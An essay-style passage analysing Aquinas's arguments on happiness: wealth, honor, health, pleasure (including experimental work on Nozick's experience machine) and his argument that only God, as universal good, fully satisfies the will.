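**Other goods are missing.** Aquinas considers the four goods one at a time, and a rich person may certainly be ignorant or ill. But someone could have money, honor, health and wisdom together. The argument therefore works only if happiness lies in a single good that brings every necessary good with it, rather than in a collection of goods. Otherwise it shows only that a rich person needs other things too. The same reasoning would rule out health and friendship, since a healthy person may be lonely and a person with good friends may be ill.

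The example of health causes Aquinas some trouble because he says in question 4 that a soul can be perfectly happy without its body, so bodily health can hardly be necessary for perfect happiness. He also says that happiness "in all ways perfect" requires a body in perfect condition, and that a soul's happiness grows in extent, though not in intensity, when it gets its body back. So health belongs to happiness in its fullest form but is not essential to it. A defender of wealth might ask for similar flexibility about what counts as necessary. Wisdom is a better example, because no one would call a person who lacked it complete.

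**They can harm their owner.** For wealth, Aquinas cites Ecclesiastes, but he gives no evidence for the other three. He says more about fame in *De Regno*, his treatise on kingship. In the excerpts in First Things' *Going for glory*, he warns that rulers who wanted glory in war have died along with their armies and left their countries under enemy control, and that many people who want glory only pretend to be virtuous. In the question on vainglory in New Advent, he lists vices that the desire for glory produces, including hypocrisy and obstinacy, the refusal to believe someone who knows better. But these are effects of wanting fame, and the argument is about having it. Better examples would be the stalkers who follow famous people and the assassins who target powerful ones.

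Almost any good can harm someone in the wrong circumstances. An army may conscript a young man because he is healthy, and a woman may lose her savings by guaranteeing a friend's loan. Even virtue can do harm, and Aristotle remarks in the *Ethics* that courage has destroyed some people just as wealth has destroyed others. Aquinas assumes that a good which leads to harm even by accident cannot be the complete good. If so, nothing available in this life is the complete good. He would accept that, but then the argument applies no more to honor or power than to any other good in this life.

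**They come from outside.** Aquinas's premise is that people are naturally directed toward happiness from within. He also needs to assume that people must be able to obtain whatever they naturally seek mainly through what is within them. This is not always true. Hunger comes from within, but food comes from outside, and in a drought getting it depends on luck.

Friendship clearly fails this test, because it takes another person, and people often meet their friends by chance. Health partly passes, since the body heals itself, but it also depends on clean water and on the genes a person happens to inherit. Perfect happiness itself is a harder case, because Aquinas thinks nobody can reach it without God's help. He answers in question 5 that nature gave human beings free will, with which they can turn to God, and that what we can do through our friends we can in a way do ourselves. But a man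 whose friends elect him mayor could also say that he gained office in a way by himself. Aquinas could reply that God's help is not luck, but he would then have to rely on the part that luck plays in politics, which varies a good deal from case to case.

The argument about missing goods is the most persuasive of the four, because a defender of honor or power can hardly deny that a person needs other things too. The other three depend more on views that Aquinas defends elsewhere.

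### Esteem from people one respects

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem, and the few people who can follow the proof admire it. She has checked every line, so she does not need their admiration as evidence. She still cares about being admired, and that does not seem foolish. A defender of honor could say that the esteem of people whose judgment one respects is good in itself, and that Aquinas has shown only that it is not the whole of happiness.

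This can't be true of just any esteem. If the same people admired a plagiarist by mistake, their admiration would do him no credit, and Boethius would expect him to be ashamed of it. The defender should say instead that deserved esteem is good, so that an excellence is worth more to the person who has it when the right people recognize it. This version withstands the argument from signs, because a sign can have value of its own. A letter of thanks, for example, is a response to a kindness, but it gives the recipient more than confirmation of having been kind.

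Article 2 is compatible with this, since Aquinas says there only that happiness does not lie “principally” in honor. The obstacle is his remark, in the New Advent text, that people need to know themselves but do not need others to know them. He gives no argument for it there, and what he says about friendship makes it harder to accept. In question 4, he says that a happy person in this life needs friends to do good to them, to enjoy seeing them do good, and to have their help. A friendship would be strange if one person enjoyed the other's goodness but did not care whether the other saw any goodness in them. If friends normally esteem each other, esteem is part of something that earthly happiness requires.

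Aquinas says in the same question that perfect happiness does not require friends, since a single soul alone with God would be happy, and that the only glory essential to happiness is glory with God. But he allows that the company of friends adds to the well-being of the blessed, and he quotes Augustine's suggestion that they see one another and rejoice in their fellowship.

A painter's work might be admired by the critics she most respects without her ever hearing of it or their opinion affecting her life. If she is no better off for their admiration, then what mattered to the mathematician was probably the pleasure or encouragement of hearing about it, and Aquinas can accept both. If she is better off, recognition has value apart from its effects. People will probably disagree about whether she is, but Aquinas's remark about self-knowledge commits him to saying that she is not.

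## The case for health and pleasure, and Aquinas's answer

In the earlier examples, Mill's miser loves money because owning it pleases him, and a mathematician may care about her colleagues' admiration because she enjoys hearing of it. If people want most things for the pleasure they bring, pleasure is a better candidate for happiness than any of them. Aquinas discusses pleasure in article 6 of *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, after a shorter article on the goods of the body.

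### Health and the ship's captain

The first argument for bodily goods is a verse from Ecclesiasticus that ranks health above all riches. The other two start from the premise that everything seeks to exist. A person needs a healthy body to stay alive, so health seems closest to what everything wants most. This has force because sick people often want to be well more than anything else.

Aquinas answers that a captain has to keep his ship afloat, but this can't be his final aim, because a ship is for sailing. Human beings are likewise in the care of their own reason and will, and they too exist for something beyond themselves, so their final aim can't be just to go on existing. Aquinas's only reason for saying that they exist for something further is that a human being is not the highest good. This won't convince someone who doubts that people are for anything in the way that ships are. But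 the comparison also makes the more modest point that staying alive is not much of an aim by itself. A woman who recovers from a long illness, for example, still has to decide what to do with her life.

Aquinas adds that even if survival were the final aim, happiness would not be a bodily good, because human existence involves both soul and body, and the body exists for the soul as a tool exists for its user. He also observes that elephants outlive us, lions are stronger and deer are faster, yet we surpass them all in happiness.

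Aquinas accepts that existence is better than anything else if "existence" includes every perfection a thing could have, but only God exists in that way. A creature's existence is limited, and further perfections make it better. Living things are better than things that merely exist, and things that understand are better than things that merely live.

The body still matters a good deal to Aquinas. In *Of Those Things That Are Required For Happiness*, he says that people in this life cannot think without mental images, which depend on a bodily organ, so even a philosopher's happiness depends on the body. In *What Is Happiness*, he adds that after the resurrection the soul's happiness will overflow into the body and its senses. Trabbic, in *The Human Body and Human Happiness in Aquinas's Summa Theologiae*, finds it odd that scholars have paid so little attention to this side of Aquinas's thought,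 given how firmly Aquinas insists that a human being is a unity of body and soul.

### The case for pleasure

In article 6, Aquinas uses *delectatio*, or delight, for every kind of enjoyment, including the enjoyment of understanding something. *Voluptas*, or pleasure, usually means bodily enjoyment, which he says came to be called by that name because more people are familiar with it.

Aquinas considers three arguments that happiness consists in pleasure. The first is that people want happiness for itself and other things for its sake, and pleasure seems to fit this description exactly. Aristotle thought it ridiculous to ask people why they want pleasure. A man may work overtime to save for a boat, and want the boat because he enjoys sailing, but it would be strange to ask why he wants to enjoy himself. The second argument is that nothing moves desire as strongly as pleasure, which can absorb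 people so much that they disregard every other good. The third is that everything wants pleasure, including wise people, fools and animals.

These arguments support hedonism, the theory that a life goes well exactly to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Bramble (2016) lists Democritus, Epicurus, Bentham and Mill among its historical defenders. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, one of its best-known defenders today, defines hedonism in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* as the claims that pleasure is the only thing that is good for any being and that pleasure is good simply because it is pleasant.

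A hedonist can agree that friendship, knowledge and success make people's lives better, but holds that they do so by making life more enjoyable or less painful. This single principle explains why such different things are good for us. It also explains why a painter seems no better off when critics she never hears of admire her work.

Aquinas's "on the contrary" passage quotes Boethius, who says that pleasures end in sadness and that, if they could make people happy, we would have to call animals happy too. The second remark is an early form of the complaint that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, names this complaint as one of two main causes of the theory's decline. By itself it isn't very damaging, because a hedonist can say that a contented pig has a good life for a pig, and that people can enjoy music and jokes as well as food. The first remark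 is too general, since heavy drinking often ends in sadness but a walk in the woods usually doesn't. Aquinas doesn't rely on either remark in his own answer.

### Delight as a proper accident

His answer depends on a distinction between what a thing is and what follows from it. A human being, on the definition he uses, is a rational mortal animal. The ability to laugh is not part of the definition, but it always comes with being human. Aquinas calls such a feature a proper accident, where “accident” means a feature of a thing and has nothing to do with chance. He argues that delight is related to happiness in much the same way:

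1. People feel delight because they have a good that suits them, whether in reality, in hope or in memory.
2. If the good is complete, having it is happiness. If it is incomplete, having it is a share in happiness, which may be close, remote or merely apparent.
3. In either case, the delight follows from having the good.
4. Even the delight of complete happiness is therefore a consequence of happiness and not its essence.

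A father whose daughter has recovered from a dangerous fever is delighted because she is well. He doesn't think his delight is what makes her recovery good, and if he did, we would think he had it backwards.

Aquinas still holds that happiness must include delight. In *Of Those Things That Are Required For Happiness*, he distinguishes four ways in which one thing can be necessary for another. It can prepare for the other, as instruction prepares for knowledge; complete it, as the soul completes the body's life; help it from outside, as friends help with an undertaking; or always accompany it, as heat accompanies fire. Delight is necessary for happiness in the fourth way, so anyone who sees God will be delighted without needing anything more.

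Much depends on what pleasure is. Crisp distinguishes two theories. According to internalism, enjoyable experiences share a special feeling. According to externalism, an experience is enjoyable because we take a certain attitude to it, such as wanting it. Aquinas is closer to externalism, since he thinks of delight as desire at rest. But externalism concerns attitudes to experiences, whereas Aquinas thinks people can delight in almost anything, including a daughter's health.

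Crisp defends internalism, which casts doubt on the first step of the argument. A hot bath feels good on a cold day, and the pleasure doesn't seem to require some other good for the bather to enjoy. Aquinas would say that warmth suits a cold body and that the pleasure comes from sensing it. Crisp could reply that the warmth is good for the bather only because it feels pleasant. Crisp's order of explanation is at least as natural as Aquinas's for the bath, but much less natural for the father.

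### Wanting delight for its own sake

Aquinas accepts most of the first argument for pleasure. He agrees that people want delight for itself, in the sense that they don't want it for any further purpose. But delight depends on the good that people delight in, because that good causes it and makes it the kind of delight it is. Enjoying a song differs from enjoying a crossword because songs differ from crosswords. Aquinas compares desire and delight to a heavy object's fall and its coming to rest, which in medieval physics had the same natural cause. In the same way, people want a good and want to rest in it because it is good.

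In question 4 Aquinas asks whether seeing God or delighting in the sight is the more important part of happiness. He argues briefly that seeing is more important because it causes the delight, and a cause is greater than its effect. This can't be right as a general rule, since medicine causes health and health is better than medicine. His main argument, which is more convincing, is that the will rests in an activity because the activity is good, rather than seeking a good activity in order to rest in it.

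The same article raises a good objection, that pleasure looks like the goal of eating and mating. Animals do these things because they are pleasant, and nature seems to have attached the pleasure so that animals will not neglect them. Aquinas agrees that animals act for the sake of pleasure, since they perceive only particular pleasant things through their senses. But he says that God attached the pleasure for the sake of the activity, and that human beings can understand this and aim at the good itself. A hedonist could accept that pleasure serves to keep animals alive and still say that it is what makes their lives worth living. As with money, a thing's natural purpose may not determine how much it is worth to us.

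In *Of The Goodness And Malice Of Pleasures*, Aquinas says that one pleasure can be called the greatest of human goods, because the final end is either God or the enjoyment of God, and that enjoyment includes a kind of pleasure. He disagrees with Plato, who, as Aquinas understands him, thought that no pleasure could be the highest good because every pleasure belongs to a process of change, such as filling an empty stomach. Aquinas replies that people also enjoy thinking about what they already know.

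But Aquinas adds that this pleasure is the greatest good because it is complete rest in the complete good, and not simply because it is a pleasure. Similarly, he says, one kind of knowledge can be supremely valuable without every kind being so. He thinks the value of a pleasure depends on what we take pleasure in, so pleasure in cruelty is bad however pleasant it is. Crisp disagrees, because he thinks pleasantness is all that makes any pleasure good.

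Aquinas thinks the Epicureans, who held that every pleasure is good, confused what is good in itself with what is good for a particular person in a particular condition. He says poisonous things are sometimes good for a leper to eat, though they don't suit human beings in general. Similarly, a person can enjoy something only because they are in a bad state or mistaken about it.

### Bodily pleasure

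The argument so far applies to every delight, including that of the saints. Aquinas then argues that bodily pleasure does not accompany complete happiness even as a proper accident. Bodily pleasure comes from goods that the senses perceive, and the senses perceive only particular things, such as the sweetness of one peach, because they use bodily organs. The intellect, which he thinks has no organ of its own, can grasp universals such as sweetness in general, which covers an unlimited number of particular cases. He concludes that a good the senses can perceive is very small compared with the good of the soul and can't be the complete good.

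This is the weaker of his two arguments. It shows at most that thought has a wider range than taste, which doesn't make the things we think about better for us than the things we taste. We can think about toothache in general, for example, and toothache is bad for us. The argument also depends on Aquinas's view that the intellect works without a bodily organ, which many readers will reject. He has a simpler reason, that the will wants goodness without limit, but he states it only in the last two articles. That reason would rule out every limited good, so it isn't specific to bodily pleasure.

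Aquinas does not object to bodily pleasure as such. In *Of The Goodness And Malice Of Pleasures*, he rejects the view that all pleasure is bad, partly because nobody can live without some bodily pleasure. If people who preach against pleasure then enjoy themselves, he says, their example will encourage pleasure more than their teaching discourages it. Sex between a husband and wife interrupts their use of reason, as sleep does, but he thinks neither is wrong for that reason.

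He also explains why bodily pleasures are so popular. Human knowledge begins with the senses, so we notice sensing more easily than thinking, and more people want the pleasures of the senses. This answers the second argument for pleasure, because a strong attraction to something doesn't prove that it is the highest good. He adds in question 4 that delight in an activity usually helps it, since people take more care and persevere longer when they enjoy what they are doing. Delight in something else distracts them, as when someone trying to read smells dinner.

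Aquinas replies to the third argument that everything wants delight in the same way that it wants the good, and wants delight because of the good. So the fact that everyone wants delight doesn't show that delight is the highest good.

### A discovery that turned out to be false

Suppose a chemist believes she has found a cheap way to make a malaria drug, and for six months she is overjoyed. Then a colleague repeats the experiment and finds that a dirty flask caused the result. A second chemist really does find such a method and is exactly as happy.

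The first chemist's joy was real, but on Aquinas's account it came from a good she only seemed to have. He would say that her pleasure was good in a limited way at best. A hedonist has to say that the two chemists were equally well off during those six months, if the rest of their lives was equally pleasant. For Aquinas, the second chemist was better off throughout, because only she had made a discovery.

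The first chemist's reaction to the news gives him some support. She is sorry that there was no discovery, not that she missed out on pleasure, since she had six months of it. So the discovery must have been what she wanted, and she was happy because she thought she had it.

A hedonist can accept all this as a description of her desires and still deny that a real discovery would have been good for her apart from the pleasure it gave her. A patient may feel relieved because he believes a lump is harmless, yet the relief itself may be what makes his evening better. Aquinas has shown that this kind of joy depends on believing in some other good, but whether people are better off when the belief is true is a further question.

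### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to isolate this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience they wanted. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. He asked readers whether they would plug in for life and expected most to refuse. If they are right to refuse, something besides pleasure must matter.

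This doesn't strictly follow from the fact that people refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people may value wealth too, but that doesn't make it a mistake not to value it. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about real life for its own sake because it is good in itself. It should trouble Mill in particular, because he put so much weight on what people actually desire. He could reply that contact with reality has become part of what pleases them, as money has for the miser. But people in the machine would think they were in contact with reality, so they would be just as pleased.

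Several philosophers have tested Nozick's prediction. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original case to 79 first-year students, and most of them chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that it would not work properly. Guido Löhr's 2018 study, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that among people who chose reality, 46% of the professional philosophers and 39% of the others had imagined the case incorrectly.

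De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people were simply reluctant to change their lives, which is called status quo bias. He reversed the story by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were really millionaires in Monaco.

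But if status quo bias affects the answers, it would favor the machine in these cases. Weijers tried to remove the bias toward either option by telling students about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris had to choose one for the rest of his life, and would then forget having chosen and believe he was in reality. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and friends.

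In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Boris would enjoy life in the machine far more than real life. People who think reality matters might still recommend the machine because they think a large gain in pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

| Study | Choice | Machine | Reality |
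|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original case | 16% | 84% |
| De Brigard | stay in the machine, or leave it for prison | 87% | 13% |
| De Brigard | stay in the machine, or leave it for a millionaire's life | 50% | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with much more pleasure in the machine | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure in both | 10% | 90% |

The samples are small, with only 24 people answering De Brigard's prison question and about eighty answering Weijers's question about Boris. In an earlier version of Weijers's question, 60% recommended the machine if Boris had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% if it would be new to him. This suggests that status quo bias plays some part, though the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

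Rowland's result is the most direct test of hedonism, because a hedonist should think it makes no difference which life Boris chooses. The survey didn't offer that answer, but it asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said the choice made no difference. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more enjoyable. But a forced choice between equally pleasant lives can't show how much people value reality, since they might value it only enough to break a tie.

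Together, the experiments suggest that most people think a real life is better than an equally pleasant illusion, but that many would give up reality for enough extra pleasure. De Brigard draws a stronger conclusion in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he still attributes the reluctance to plug in to factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion, and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds like Second Life. Weijers concludes only that his improved case provides no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

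The results are mixed for Aquinas. They fit his view that joy in an unreal good lacks something, but he would never accept that more pleasure could make up for what is missing. A survey wouldn't worry him, since he thinks most people are wrong about happiness, but for the same reason he can't appeal to majority opinion against the hedonist.

The machine is also an imperfect test of his view, because some of the goods that he values most might survive inside it. If a woman in the tank works through a mathematical proof, she really does understand it. She has no real friends there and never actually helps anyone, but her knowledge of mathematics is as good as anybody's. (In Weijers's version people only seem to make their own decisions, so perhaps they would only seem to think as well.)

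### Is enjoyment part of happiness?

Most interpreters take Aquinas to mean that delight is not part of happiness, because it only follows from it. On their view, the essence of perfect happiness is seeing God, which is an act of the intellect alone, and delight accompanies that act. The Jesuit commentators of Coimbra already defended this reading around 1600.

The best support for Aquinas's answer on pleasure is in *What Is Happiness*, where he asks whether happiness is an act of the intellect or of the will. He says happiness is the attainment of the final end, and the will can't attain anything by itself. It desires an end that is absent and delights in one that is present, but neither makes the end present. A miser, for example, can't get money just by wanting it. He has to obtain it first, and then he enjoys having it. In the same way, people attain God through the intellect and then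 delight in him through the will. Aquinas concludes that the essence of happiness is an act of the intellect.

Stenberg (2016), in *Aquinas on the Relationship between the Vision and Delight in Perfect Happiness*, argues instead that happiness consists in both the vision of God and delight in God, with the vision as the more important. He gives several reasons in his dissertation:

- In article 6 Aquinas says that happiness does not “principally” lie in delights, which suggests that it partly does.
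- In question 3, article 1, he says that the very essence of happiness is the “attainment or enjoyment” of the final end.
- In question 5 he says that one person is happier than another by enjoying God more.
- He calls delight only “like” a proper accident, so the comparison may be a rough model of how two parts of happiness are related.

Stenberg also points to the debates of the time. Aquinas's teacher Albert the Great had compared the vision to matter and the delight to form, which made the delight seem more important. The Franciscan John Pecham thought happiness lay mainly in an act of the will. Aquinas may have been so concerned to put the vision first that he didn't worry about seeming to leave delight out.

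The first of these reasons is weak, because Aquinas also says that happiness does not lie "principally" in honor and, two articles later, that it cannot lie in honor at all. The point about question 5 is not decisive either, since people who see God more clearly would presumably enjoy him more as well. And Aquinas's argument about attainment, which he uses to support the claim that the essence of happiness cannot be an act of the will, doesn't depend on the comparison with proper accidents. Stenberg's reading does make better sense of the phrase "attainment or enjoyment" and of the passage where Aquinas calls a pleasure the greatest human good, but the standard reading better fits Aquinas's most direct discussion of the question.

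On the standard reading, article 6 shows that delight is no part of the essence of happiness. Stenberg reads it as showing only that delight is not the whole of happiness and that its value depends on the activity people are enjoying. This still contradicts Crisp, who thinks that pleasure is good simply because it is pleasant. But if Stenberg is right, Aquinas could not reject pleasure just by saying that it follows from happiness, because pleasure would follow from one part of happiness and be another part itself.

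Stenberg has since extended his reading to happiness of every kind. In *Perfect Happiness* (2025), a chapter of his book *Aquinas and the Ethics of Happiness*, he describes perfect happiness as a single complex activity that includes seeing God and enjoying him as much as possible. In another chapter, *The Heart of Happiness* (2025), he argues that for Aquinas happiness always consists in doing something genuinely good and enjoying it.

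This matters most for people who do good things without enjoying them. A nurse might do excellent work during a long depression and take no pleasure in it. On Stenberg's reading, she isn't happy in her work, even in the limited way that is possible on earth. If only the activity counts, it is harder to explain why she isn't. Aquinas could say that the quality of her work must suffer, since people usually take more care over what they enjoy, but perhaps it doesn't. Stenberg's reading lets Aquinas agree with the hedonist that a happy life requires enjoyment, while denying that every enjoyment will do.

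It also implies that the chemist with the dirty flask may have been partly happy during those six months after all. She had not made the discovery that delighted her, but she was partly happy if she also enjoyed the research itself and the work was careful and worthwhile.

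## The case for the goods of the soul, and Aquinas's step to God

If delight comes from having some other good, as Aquinas argues in article 6, the soul is the obvious place to look for that good. A sensible person might delight in wisdom, understanding and virtue, and Aristotle defined happiness as activity in accordance with perfect virtue. Aquinas goes beyond this definition in two more articles of *The Things That Man’s Beatitude Lies In*, where he asks whether happiness lies in a good of the soul and then whether it lies in any created good.

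### The case for virtue and knowledge

The objections to wealth and power mostly do not apply to virtue. People also want knowledge for itself, as when a retired engineer learns ancient Greek without having any use for it. In *Of The Attainment Of Happiness*, the fifth question of the treatise, Aquinas says that misfortune can disturb a virtuous person's happiness in this life but cannot take it away completely, because bearing misfortune well is also an act of virtue.

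Aquinas gives three arguments for the goods of the soul in article 7, one of them by elimination. Human goods are external, bodily or goods of the soul, and he has already ruled out the first two. *Whether any created good constitutes man's happiness* (2020), a chapter of J. Budziszewski's commentary on the treatise, points out that friendship, beauty and meaningful work, which the earlier articles do not discuss, also seem to belong to one of these three groups.

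Another argument starts from love. We love a friend more than the money we want for him. Whatever good a person wants, he wants for himself, so he must love himself more than any of those goods. But we love happiness most of all, so happiness must be something within us. The remaining argument is that happiness perfects a person, and a thing's perfection belongs to that thing, so happiness must belong to the person.

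### What the soul attains

Aquinas accepts that happiness belongs to the soul, since he uses the word to mean attaining the final end. In *What Is Happiness* he also agrees with Aristotle that happiness is an activity, since an ability is incomplete until someone uses it. But he thinks the thing that makes people happy when they attain it lies outside the soul.

Aquinas gives two reasons why no good of the soul can be the final end. The first is that the soul by itself is only potentially wise or good, and becomes so by learning and practice. Whatever is potential exists for the sake of what completes it, as the ability to do geometry exists for doing geometry, so the soul cannot be its own final end. This is a good reason not to make a talent the goal of one's life, but it does not apply to actually doing geometry, which is no longer merely potential. The second reason covers activities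 as well. The will wants universal good, meaning goodness without limit, and any good in the soul has only a limited share of it. This is also the main premise of article 8, so his case against the Aristotelian is only as strong as the argument there.

An Aristotelian might also doubt that every good activity has an object outside the person. Knowing and loving do, and their value depends partly on what a person knows or loves. Understanding why the planets move as they do, for example, is better than knowing how many tiles are on a floor. But dancing may not have such an object, because a dancer need not be trying to attain anything beyond the dance. Aquinas would answer that dancing is not the highest human activity. In question 3 he ranks activities by the ability they use and the object they concern, and he puts the intellect's contemplation of God at the top.

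Aquinas accepts the argument by elimination if "goods of the soul" includes whatever the soul can know and love, since God is then a good of the soul. To the argument from love, he replies that we love happiness as a thing we want, and ourselves as the people we want it for. A mother may love her son more than the house she hopes to buy him, but it does not follow that what he needs is already inside him. To the third argument, he replies that happiness can perfect the soul even though its object is outside the soul, because the attainment of happiness is in the soul.

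### The argument of article 8

Aquinas's argument that no created good can make people happy is only a few sentences long:

1. Happiness is the complete good, which puts desire entirely to rest. Otherwise something would remain to be desired, and it would not be the final end.
2. The object of the will is universal good, just as the object of the intellect is universal truth.
3. Only universal good, therefore, can put the will to rest.
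4. Every creature has goodness by participation, so its goodness is limited.
5. Universal good therefore exists only in God.
6. Happiness therefore lies in God alone.

Step 1 follows from Aquinas's definition of the final end, though in *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings* the Catholic moral theologian Germain Grisez rejects the ideal of complete satisfaction.

Step 2 is plausible if it means that people can want anything they think is good. A cow wants grass and water, but a person can want justice for strangers or a proof of a theorem. Aquinas's explanation is that we can think about goodness in general, so our desires are not confined to what we can see, smell or taste.

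Step 3 does not follow from this. A traveler may be able to enjoy any kind of food and still be satisfied with one good dinner. Aquinas needs the stronger claim that people want every good, not just that they can want any good. Pruss (2010), in *The insatiaty of the will*, tries to defend this claim, though he isn't sure that it is what Aquinas meant. He argues that however many friends we have, we could still wish for another with a different combination of qualities, and that we can enjoy only a finite number of goods at a time. A wonderful conversation may satisfy us for an evening, but only because it distracts us from what else we lack, and he thinks true happiness should not depend on distraction. He adds that committing ourselves to some activities means giving up others, which brings a kind of sorrow.

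Pruss assumes that we want every created good we could have, but we can recognize that something is good without wanting it for ourselves. A surgeon who gave up the violin at eighteen may miss it all her life, or she may admire other people's playing without any wish to take it up again. If we don't want every such good, a person could be fully aware of many goods she lacks and still be content.

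Step 4 is easier to accept. A symphony and a friendship, for example, each have a goodness the other lacks. Aquinas also considers whether happiness might lie in becoming like the angels, since they are higher than human beings, or in the good of the entire universe, since a part exists for the sake of the whole. He replies that the goodness of an angel and of the universe is finite, and that the universe exists for God's sake. Someone who thinks the universe exists for no purpose will reject the last point, but the reply about finite goodness does not depend on it. Even if the universe contained infinitely many goods, Pruss's point that we can enjoy only so many at once would still apply.

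Step 5 requires that God exist and have all goodness, which Aquinas argued for in Part I of the *Summa*. A person who accepts the first four steps but not God's existence could conclude that nothing will ever satisfy us. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer held this view. He thought that human desires are limitless and that no satisfaction in the world could quiet them. *God and Happiness* (Shea 2024) discusses him as a representative pessimist.

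Aquinas rejects this conclusion because he thinks a natural desire cannot be pointless. *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God* (2007) explains that he understands desire as a thing's orientation toward what would complete it, so a natural desire that nothing could fulfil would not be a desire. The twentieth-century Thomist Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange turns the same idea into a proof of God's existence in *Man's Ultimate Purpose And Goal*. But Aquinas also says that the desire for money has no limit, and he attributes that desire to a disordered craving rather than inferring that an infinite sum of money exists. Garrigou-Lagrange similarly holds that the desire for complete happiness comes from the nature of the will and not from imagination or error. Schopenhauer could agree about where this desire comes from and still deny that anything satisfies it, unless he already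 accepted that natural desires are never pointless.

### Two meanings of "universal good"

Pruss also objects, more basically, that Aquinas uses "universal" in two senses. When Aquinas says that the will's object is universal good, he means that the will can want any good a person can have. But he calls God the universal good because all other goods are good by participating in God. The argument seems to move from wanting goodness of every kind to wanting one particular being.

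Froelich (2008), in *On the Common Goods*, gives the scholastic terms for a similar distinction. A thing can be common in predication (*in praedicando*), because it is true of many things, or common in causation (*in causando*), because many things depend on it. In a family, being human is common to all the cousins in predication, and their grandmother is common to them in causation. Someone who would be glad to meet any of the cousins does not necessarily want to meet the grandmother.

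Aquinas thinks people can want happiness without consciously wanting God. In Part I of the *Summa* he says that we naturally know God in a confused way, because we naturally desire happiness and our happiness is God. He compares this to knowing that someone is approaching without knowing that it is Peter. Gomes, in *Os seis tipos de bens no Tratado da Felicidade*, collects the passages where Aquinas discusses "good in common" and argues that it is a separate item from God on his list of goods. In this life, people cannot help wanting good in common, but they can refuse God, because they do not yet see that happiness and God are necessarily connected.

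This suggests a better way to read article 8. Aquinas can say that people want a good that leaves no other good lacking, whatever they imagine it to be, and that only God fits this description. He then need not say that wanting goodness in general is the same as wanting God. The objection becomes a question about step 5, whether a single being could contain every good that people want.

### The reply from participation

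Aquinas thinks it could because creatures are good by participation, which means that they have part of goodness and have it from a source. An iron bar in a fire is hot, but its heat comes from the fire and is less than the fire's. In the same way, creatures have a limited goodness that comes from God, who is goodness itself and does not get it from anything else. The bar's heat is really in the bar, and Aquinas likewise thinks that creatures have a goodness of their own. He does not accept a Platonic view, which he describes in *De veritate*, that things are good only by the first goodness, as individual people are human by sharing in a separate "man" and not by any humanity in themselves.

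If all goodness comes from God in this way, whatever is good about music or friendship exists in God without the limits it has here. Pruss concludes that a person who had God would not need Albert Einstein's friendship to satisfy the will, because they would already have the source of its value. Shea similarly argues that if something a critic thinks God lacks is a real good, the divine nature already contains it. Aquinas writes in *Of The Attainment Of Happiness* that the blessed lack no desirable good, and he quotes Augustine's remark that someone who knows God and other things too is no happier for knowing the other things.

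This removes the ambiguity, but only if God contains the goods he causes. Someone can meet a composer without hearing her symphonies. Thomists have argued about a related point. *The Common Good and Its Primacy* (2023) describes a dispute from the 1940s, in which the Dominican Ignatius Eschmann accused the philosopher Charles De Koninck of making God merely a universal good *in causando* (in causing), when people seek him as a universal good *in essendo* (in his very being). Article 8's argument requires God to be a universal good in the second sense, since a cause that lacked the goodness of its effects would leave something further to desire.

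Some goods seem to depend on limits that God does not have. Courage requires danger, and part of the fun of chess is that either player might lose. A Thomist can say that God has whatever is good in courage, such as a firm attachment to what is right, without the danger. This reply is plausible for courage, but it is harder to say what in God would correspond to the fun of a close chess game.

Aristotle would have objected at an earlier step, to the idea of goodness itself. *Thinking about Good* quotes his statement in the *Ethics* that "good" does not correspond to a single idea. The goodness of a meal and the goodness of a proof may have little in common, in which case no one thing could have all of both. *Thinking about Good* also reports a 1974 paper by Andre von Ivanka arguing that Aquinas sides with Plato here and formally contradicts Aristotle. Aquinas holds that things are good in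 different ways but that all their perfections are likenesses of God's being. In *God's Goodness*, a question in Part I, he uses this to answer the objection that many things do not know God and so cannot desire him. He says that all things seek God in seeking their own perfections. A reader unconvinced by Part I has little reason to accept step 5, because article 8 contains no separate argument for it.

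### The parallel with the intellect

Aquinas also compares the will with the intellect, whose object is universal truth. Shea makes this a separate premise in his reconstruction of article 8 and adds that no finite amount of truth or goodness will ever satisfy us. The comparison helps Aquinas because questions about causes can lead back to a single source. In question 3, he gives the example of a man who sees an eclipse, knows that it must have a cause, and keeps inquiring until he finds out what it is. If everything has one first cause, this curiosity will not end until the man understands that cause.

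Desire may not work in the same way. Someone who asks why the sun went dark is looking for a cause, but people can enjoy a peach without looking for the source of its goodness. Gomes reports a similar criticism by the mid-twentieth-century scholar William O'Connor, who thought that later commentators had confused the intellect's natural desire for knowledge with the will's natural desire for happiness. On O'Connor's reading, the natural desire for God is the intellect's desire to see God directly, and it arises only when a person knows that God exists. If he is right, the eclipse example supports a claim about what would satisfy curiosity, and Aquinas still needs participation to explain why the same being would satisfy every other desire.

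### Can a limited creature want an unlimited good?

The last objection in article 8 is that people do not naturally desire more than they are able to have, and a human being is a limited creature, so some created good ought to be enough for happiness.

Aquinas answers by distinguishing a thing from its attainment. Whatever becomes part of a person is finite, and a created good can be as great as any good of that kind. But people are also capable of a good "as of an object", in the words of the translation in *Thomas Aquinas on Happiness*, and that object can be infinite. A child can understand that the whole numbers never end, although the child's thought is finite. Similarly, Aquinas thinks a finite act of the mind can have God as its object.

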